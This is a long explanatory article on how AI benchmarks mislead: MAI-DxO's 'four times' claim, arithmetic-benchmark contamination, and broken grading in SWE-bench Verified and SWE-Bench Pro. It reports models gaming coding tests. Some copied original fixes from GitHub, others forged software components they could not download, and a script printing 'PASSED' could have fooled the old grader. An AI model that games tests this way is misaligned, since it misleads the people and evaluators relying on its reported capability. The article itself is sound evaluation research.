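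A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale and counts a 4 or 5 as correct. Doctors who checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies found none that gave away the diagnosis. Doctors also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the grading model on only five.

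Microsoft's own entry, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, it asked the patient about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right for $795.

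Running on o3, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% in its most accurate version. The 21 doctors who tried the benchmark averaged 19.9%. The paper's abstract calls the 80% result "four times higher" than the average for generalist physicians, and the press repeated the comparison. In Fortune, the headline of *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) said "four times more accurately than doctors", omitting "generalist". The article also wrongly says that the system is trained using the medical licensing exam. MAI-DxO involves no training of its own, only instructions to an existing model.

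Most of the accuracy of Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors came from o3, an existing model that scored 78.6% on its own. Without a budget limit, the panel raised this to 81.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, and reduced the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. It helped weaker models more. The "four times" figure is therefore largely due to how badly the real doctors did, and the panel contributed little to it.

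Their low score is easy to understand. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, who would often send such patients to a specialist. They averaged 12 minutes per case. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, since they might have found the published cases and read the answers. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* explained these restrictions and added that the doctors could not consult colleagues or textbooks either.

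One flaw in the comparison put the AI at a disadvantage. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's 80% score covers all 304, and the AI systems tended to do better on the recent ones. Most of those recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the result.

### How the "four times" became 1.7

Microsoft published a new version of the study in Science in October 2026. The new version also tested doctors who could use textbooks and online references, and it added a set of more typical cases from emergency departments. The 2026 figures below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

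| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references (2025) | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Journal cases, doctors without references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Journal cases, doctors with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Emergency department cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 2.1 |

MAI-DxO's score hardly changes from row to row. The ratio falls because the doctors do better, first when they can look things up and then when the cases are less unusual. The last column shows the ratio a perfect system would have reached. Even a perfect system could not be four times as accurate as doctors who get 47% right. A ratio that large is possible only on cases where doctors usually fail, and the journal chooses its cases partly for their difficulty.

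News outlets could therefore choose from several ratios for the same study. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) rounded up the ratio for doctors working without references. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) used "more than twice as accurate" and specified generalists in the headline.

The lead in percentage points shrinks too, from 61 on the journal cases without references to 33 on the emergency cases. But 33 points is still very large, and it is probably the most useful number in the study because it comes from more ordinary patients. Comparing against doctors who could use references is also fairer than the original comparison. The earlier worry that these doctors would look up the published answers seems exaggerated, since they still got nearly two-thirds of the journal cases wrong.

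EconoTimes points out that Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and that simulated cases can't show whether patients would end up healthier. The 2025 paper adds that all of the journal's patients were ill, so the cases could not show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. In everyday practice, where many patients have nothing serious, a system that always looks for a rare disease could cause a lot of unnecessary tests and worry.

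MAI-DxO also got better information than patients usually give, because the Gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms, and Microsoft's benchmark doesn't test how well the system would cope with that. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. It has not given a start date.

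### Evidence from breast screening in Sweden

Some medical AI has already gone through large trials in ordinary care. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The trial shows what an AI tool achieved when doctors used it, but the results don't apply directly to language models because the AI reads X-ray images and is not a chatbot.

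In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is usual. In the AI group, the software first estimated each woman's risk, and in most cases only one radiologist then read the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports the full results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

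Nobody knew for certain on the day of the screening which women had cancer, so to find out what the radiologists had missed, the researchers had to wait and count the cancers diagnosed before the women's next screening. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

For patients, this is a more important result than the detection rate. Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, which raises the detection rate without helping the women who have them. A fall in the number of cancers that screening misses would be better evidence of a benefit, but the trial doesn't settle whether that number fell. The saving in doctors' time is clearer. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

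## School arithmetic and the share of a score that is memory

High MedQA scores are weak evidence of how well a model would perform with patients, because an exam leaves out much of what that work involves. Contamination can make a score misleading even about the subject the exam tests, because the model may have memorized some of the answers.

The best-studied case is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which OpenAI released in 2021. Its word problems, about 8,500 in all with 1,319 in the test set, need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One begins, "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week", and asks how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) states that the best models' reported scores were above 95% by June 2024.

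### How test questions get into training data

GSM8K is on the web, so training data taken from web pages may include the letter problem many times, in copies of the dataset and in discussions that quote it. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. This catches exact copies, but it would miss this version: "Twice a week, Maria sends letters of three pages each to two of her friends. What is her yearly page count?" The two versions share no run of words longer than "twice a week", but the calculation and the answer are the same.

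A translation shares even less wording with the original. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) investigates this form of contamination in Arabic. Developers also train on problems written by other language models, and some of those may be close variants of test questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched data from the later training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that match a benchmark question in content but not in wording. They then trained models on such duplicates. At realistic rates of contamination, the duplicates could raise scores about as much as exact copies did. The models also improved on questions from the same benchmark that they had not trained on, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that merely resembled the test questions gave no such gain.

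A developer could exploit this deliberately. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which extra training brought a fairly small Llama model close to GPT-4's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

### GSM1k, a new test of the same kind

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, wanted to know how models would do on GSM8K if it had never been published. They had people write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers threw out any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the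 quality checks. The researchers then kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

The new test seems to match GSM8K closely. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from the new test, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, scored about the same on both tests, but such models solve so few of these problems that a difference would be hard to see.

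In the latest version of the paper, the largest drops are about 8 percentage points. Models from Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did better on the new test.

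Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strong models' results. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers favor the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of a fall, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for its largest model alone.

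There is also a simple mathematical reason to expect small falls at the top. Suppose that a model has memorized a share m of the test and always gets those items right, and that it solves a share r of problems it has never seen. Its score on the old test is m + (1 − m)r, so its fall on the new one is

m(1 − r).

Phi-2 solved just over half of the new problems, and its score was 6 points lower on them than on the old ones, which would mean it had memorized about 12% of the old problems. If a model that solves 95% of new problems had memorized the same share, its score would fall by only 0.6 points. A small fall therefore suggests that the score is about right, but it doesn't show that the training data was clean.

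GSM1k could also miss some of the inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test questions improves scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark. If the improvement extends to a close imitation such as GSM1k, a model could do well on both tests and still be weaker at arithmetic problems in another style.

### GSM-Symbolic and the changed numbers

Altering old questions is cheaper than writing new ones. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that a program could replace the names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models.

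In one problem, a child has building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total number of toys to a given figure, and the model has to find how many balls were in the tube. The altered numbers below are one set the template allows.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 64 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 57 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 38 |
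| Total with the bouncy balls | 62 | 286 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 127 |

Both versions require subtracting the other three numbers from the total. A model that has learned this method should solve both, while one that has only memorized "14" would fail the second.

Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, but changing the numbers mattered more, especially for small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a version that adds a sentence irrelevant to the answer. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the models solved.

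| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data. That is a much larger claim than contamination, and the middle column gives it little support, since GPT-4o's score hardly fell.

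The toy problem also shows that some of the falls may come from harder arithmetic rather than memory. Its template allows totals from 100 to 500, so it cannot produce the original total of 62. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They measured how often two small models get additions of different lengths right, and used the results to estimate how often each would complete all the arithmetic in the toy problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with Apple's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point fall, although one template cannot represent all 100. For Llama3-8B Instruct, the difference was under a point.

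Chance is another problem, because the original scores come from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes its score on the altered problems. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems, while one did significantly better. Two of these four results may be wrong. In Apple's table, Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B have exactly the same scores on the altered problems as their instruction-trained versions, despite very different scores on the originals, which looks like a copying error.

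Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation is informative. They concede that people make mistakes too, but think this is rare on problems this easy. They also checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. For a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, far less than the 8 points the model lost.

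A more careful reanalysis partly supports each side. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and accounted for differences in difficulty between problems. Eight models' scores changed significantly. The altered problems did contain larger numbers, and when the researchers accounted for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. The results cover only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so they reveal little about today's best models.

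### The irrelevant sentence

The drops in the last column of the table are too large to be due to chance, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis reached the same conclusion. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

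This is a plain mistake, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. But people who set problems usually mention things for a reason, so in other cases it may be sensible to use the extra information. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tests this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant sentences, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. The models' scores fell sharply on these, much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged the added sentence to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. In one rejected problem, the added sentence changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which could change the total. On the 117 that remained, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

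So a general failure to reason is unlikely to explain the newer models' mistakes. But the filtering could hide a smaller weakness. If language models tend to misread the same sentences, GPT-5.5 may have rejected sentences that would mislead a model but not a person. With only 117 problems, the test could also miss a real drop of three or four points.

### Ways to detect contamination

Searching the training data for benchmark text gives the most direct evidence. But outsiders rarely have the data, and word matching misses paraphrases and translations. Finding a match also doesn't prove that it raised the score. The developers of Llemma, an open mathematics model, found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it scored almost as well on GSM1k.

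Evaluators without access to the training data can hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. A model that reproduces unusual wording exactly has very probably seen it before, as when models recite fixes from the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Looser matches are harder to interpret. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied this method to six models and flagged an average of 72.5% of the MMLU questions it sampled, compared with 5% expected at random. Of the six, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%, but no exact ones on the test that asked for a missing word. The paper interprets this as diffuse memory, but DeepSeek-R1 may just be good at guessing what a question writer would put.

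A third method uses the probability that a model gives to a text. Language models assign a probability to each piece of text in light of what came before it, and tend to give higher values to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average for GSM8K's test questions as

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th piece of text and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to fall more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper's abstract calls this figure a squared correlation, but the analysis itself treats it as a plain one.) The lowest and highest values in the study came from two versions of one model, Mixtral-8x22B, before and after training to follow instructions. Their falls were similar, so the measure must depend on a lot besides contamination.

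Newer models make this method harder to use. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* cites evidence that the probabilities these models assign to seen and unseen text overlap heavily, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that later training with human feedback can erase the signal. Researchers still find signs of contamination in small open models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) flags between 21% and 78% of GSM8K items, depending on the model, and none in a version that gives the arithmetic operators new meanings. It concludes that only memorization can explain the difference, but the new version's solutions also look wrong by ordinary arithmetic, so novelty is not the only difference between the two versions.

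The fourth method compares a model's scores on old items with its scores on items newer than its training data. It needs no access to the training data or the model's probabilities, and it measures how far the old score overstates performance on new problems, which is what users care about. A lower score on the new items is evidence of overstatement only if they are no harder than the old ones. GSM1k provides good evidence that its items meet this condition, but GSM-Symbolic does not.

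Even a drop in score on well-matched problems doesn't show what inflated the original score. Math-Shepherd, a model trained partly on synthetic data, had one of the largest drops on GSM1k, although it assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training exposed it to the solution steps but not the problems themselves. Developers may also inflate a score by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark. A drop doesn't show that a model cannot reason either, since Phi-2 still solved more than half of the problems it could not have seen.

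### Tests made from recent papers

Later models may train on new test questions, so Liang and colleagues designed ArxivRollBench to be replaced every six months. A program takes passages from recent research papers in eight fields and turns them into three kinds of multiple-choice question. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with missing sentences, or choose the sentence that comes next. The researchers keep the questions private until the evaluation, then publish them and stop using them.

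Liang and colleagues also calculate how much higher a model scores on public benchmarks than on their own. For one pair of tests, with a public score p and a private score q, the formula is 2(p − q)/(p + q). A model that scores 75% on the public test and 25% on the private one would have a gap of 1. Microsoft's Phi models and Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest gaps, and the researchers interpret these gaps as overestimation.

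Much of that gap probably has other causes. MMLU, one of the public benchmarks, tests subject knowledge, and a model can know a lot of physics without being able to tell which of four sentence orders a physicist used. Some scores also suggest technical problems. Guessing among four orders would give 25%, but on computer science papers Qwen3-14B got 4.7%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got 31.0%. Phi-4-Reasoning got 2.0%. Liang and colleagues cut off replies after 50 tokens, or word pieces, and a model that reasons first can easily reach that limit before it answers. The low score then results from the test setup, but the formula still counts it as evidence that the public score is too high.

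The questions were not new to every model either, because they came from papers posted between April and September 2024, and several of the models tested, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were from 2025. Two later editions, with 1,107 and 1,121 questions, use more recent papers. They also leave empty replies out of the main score, which removes one source of error, but they still count a reply in the wrong format as a wrong answer.

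## SWE-bench and its leaked answers and faulty grading

SWE-bench scores became the standard way for AI companies to advertise a new model's programming ability. The benchmark's answers are fixes to computer programs, which can run to many lines and include names and comments that nobody would guess. This makes memorization easier to detect than in arithmetic, where a memorized answer looks the same as a calculated one. But the fixes are also harder to grade, because programmers can fix the same fault in many ways.

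### From bug report to task

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, report faults ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the project. The benchmark uses issues already fixed in 12 public projects written in Python.

One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). A programmer fixed the function and added a test that runs it on that expression and checks the result. A model is given the user's report and the code from just before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests.

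The grader runs two sets of tests on the code after the model's proposed change, or patch, is applied. Tests in the first set failed before the original repair and passed after it, so they should show whether the fault is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the repair, and check that the model has broken nothing else. A model gets the point only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

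This makes a realistic benchmark easy to build, because the projects' own programmers had already written the issues, fixes and tests. But they wrote each test to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail it.

### How 1,699 tasks became 500

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether he had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting and show a warning to anyone who used it. The test requires the exact text of that warning, which the maintainers settled in a discussion that the model is not given.

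OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks for vague issues and tests that might reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task and rated the severity of both problems from 0 to 3. A single rating of 2 or 3, or any other major flaw, excluded the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longest ones as it could, filled the remaining places at random, and released the 500 selected tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

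GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but models also did better within each level of difficulty, so faulty tasks had been making them look worse than they were.

The 500 tasks cover a narrow part of programming. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, reports that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the repairs within an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A model that scores 70% has shown it can make small, well-described repairs to famous Python projects whose code it has probably trained on.

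Brand and Denain also looked for faulty tasks that the developers had missed. They checked 40 tasks that all five leading systems had failed and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they considered relatively low.

### OpenAI's audit of the unsolved tasks

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description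 never mentioned. A further 5.1% had other faults.

Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has an example of an overly strict test. It comes with a program that draws diagrams of how software is organized. A user asked for these diagrams to show the types that programmers write into their code, so that a value marked as text would appear as "a : String". The programmer who added this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`. The test file loads that function by name before it does anything else, but the name doesn't appear in the task description. If a model's code draws perfect diagrams but its function is named `read_type_hint`, the test file fails to load and the model gets no credit.

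In the other example, from SymPy, the tests cover too much. The function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that if p divides a exactly, x = 0 is a solution, but the function leaves it out. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, for instance, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0. A model can add the missing zero and still fail. The original pull request fixed three issues at once, and its tests cover all three, while the task description contains only this one.

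If 59.4% of 138 tasks are faulty, that is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation. If no model can solve these tasks fairly, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. That would put the best model only about 14 tasks below the maximum. If it solved none of the faulty tasks, it solved nearly 97% of the others.

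The true ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and some of those may have faults that o3 happened to get past. It could also be higher, because a model can sometimes solve a faulty task by guessing the name that the tests need. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, though OpenAI suspected that it had done more than guess.

### Fixes recalled from training

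One task that aroused this suspicion comes from Django. Its tests need a new option called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that an option of this name was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django's release notes do list the option under version 4.1. The model had filled a gap in the task with knowledge of a later change to Django.

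OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the original fixes in front of it and could try 15 rounds of different prompts. All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- Google's Gemini 3 Flash got only the ID number of a task about usernames that end in a line break. It gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers where the change belonged.
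- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the ID and part of a sentence about a missing username. It wrote out the exact fix, including a check for a missing password, which the prompt had not mentioned.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word.

The Claude example is the weakest of the three. The fix for that task deleted the lines Claude quoted, so Claude could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

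Persistent questioning may also bring out memories that a model would not use while repairing a bug. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. Its examples are strong evidence that models had seen some of the answers, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It also did not release its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Without those verdicts, nobody outside the company can rescore the models with the faulty tasks removed.

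OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. In its place it suggested SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro, from 23% to 80%

Scale AI, the data company whose researchers made GSM1k, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and some of the tasks might take a professional days to complete (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The average solution changes 107 lines of code in four files, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

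The design addresses both of Verified's problems. To discourage companies from training on the answers, Scale took its public tasks from projects with licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Another 276 tasks use the private code of startups. To keep good solutions from failing over hidden requirements, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, including function names where needed. Deng and colleagues state that people verified every task.

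When SWE-Bench Pro was released, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 23.3% of its 731 public tasks. Others soon adopted the benchmark, including the Center for AI Safety, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track it. Within eight months the top score had reached 80.3%.

Better models account for only part of that rise. GPT-5 itself now scores 41.8% on Scale's leaderboard, where it runs at a high reasoning setting. The leaderboard also mixes runs that had a spending cap and a 50-step limit with runs that had no spending cap and could take up to 250 steps.

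In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all 731. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* summarizes the two results as about 30% and withdraws the recommendation the company had made five months earlier. OpenAI published the retraction the same week it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

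Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions called for one space but whose hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. With 30% of the tasks broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of those, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks were too easy to pass because weak tests accepted incomplete solutions. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the main fault the engineers chose most often. The AI agents put that figure at 4.1%.

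Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June because some models had copied solutions from the software projects' records of later changes. After it switched to DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's own researchers later reported that one leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would be worth almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark.

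### Scale AI's repaired version

SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Scale AI released with Reflection AI in October 2026, is the closest thing to a public reply to OpenAI's audit. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that the grader would run just the relevant tests. Many of those tasks may have given correct results before the repair.

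In one repaired task, a security scanner has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to preserve the applications' names, so several systems reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No system tested on the old version solved the task, but all five systems solved it once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending.

The researchers never changed a hidden test to fit the instructions. If a task needed new instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution had to solve it from the new text alone. The old grader ran in the workspace the model had just used, so a program that replaced Python with a script printing "PASSED" could get full marks without repairing anything. The researchers' new grader applies the model's patch to a fresh copy of the project, and the model cannot reach the internet while it works. Grading on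 a fresh copy exposed several models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, that had forged software components they could not download.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, failing four, and the weakest system tested scores 87.2%. Few of the best models' failures on the old version seem to have come from a lack of programming ability.

Opus 5's 99.4% is probably slightly too high. Dan and colleagues found some of the faulty tasks by studying cases that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so a task that Opus 5 failed was more likely to be fixed or removed than one it passed by luck. V2 stops models from looking up answers, but it can't stop them from reproducing answers they saw in training. It was already saturated for top models when it was released, though a subset of 51 hard tasks still separates weaker models.

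### What maintainers thought of passing patches

A project may still reject a patch that passes a fair test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and showed them 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally would and decided whether to merge each one, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

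Maintainers disagree about which patches are good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. They accepted only 68% of these, although all had already been merged. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without it, the difference was about 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected patches were just untidy or ignored the project's style. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

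The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on a rate of 68% measured on 47 patches, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 80%. A raw merge rate of 34% would be adjusted to 63% at the low end of that interval and 43% at the high end. This uncertainty is too small to explain the whole gap, but METR's margins of error leave it out, so the gap's exact size is less certain than they show.

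METR acknowledges several limits to the study. The models had one try, while a human programmer would usually get comments from a maintainer and send an improved version. Better prompts might have fixed much of the untidy code. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and might have recognized some of the old human patches. METR also found signs that merge rates were improving almost 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at the best models of their time.

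The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24 points may not apply to current models. METR took its patches from Epoch AI runs that predate a major harness upgrade. That upgrade improved models' results significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Why the audits disagree about strict tests

METR assumed that a patch that fails the tests deserves to fail. To check this, its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited from the same benchmark. The two figures differ mostly because the groups examined different things.

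| Review | Tasks examined | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, 2025 | 40 Verified tasks that five leading systems failed | 35% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% |
| METR, March 2026 | 27 Verified issues with a failed patch | 3.7% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | All 731 public Pro tasks, after a filter | 27.4% to 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 Verified tasks | 23% (strict tests only) |
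| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 731 public Pro tasks | 35% (strict tests only) |

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and impossible tasks are concentrated in that group. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. They covered three projects, none of them Django or SymPy. With only 27 issues, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 18%.

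The two groups also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular rejected patch was correct. A patch that fails an unfair test can easily be wrong anyway.

The last two rows of the table come from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), in which Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read the description and tests of every task. A task counted as too strict only if both models predicted that some reasonable solution would fail. On tasks already known to be too strict or not, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. In one of the flagged Verified tasks, a web form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The issue only requires that the crash stop, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0".

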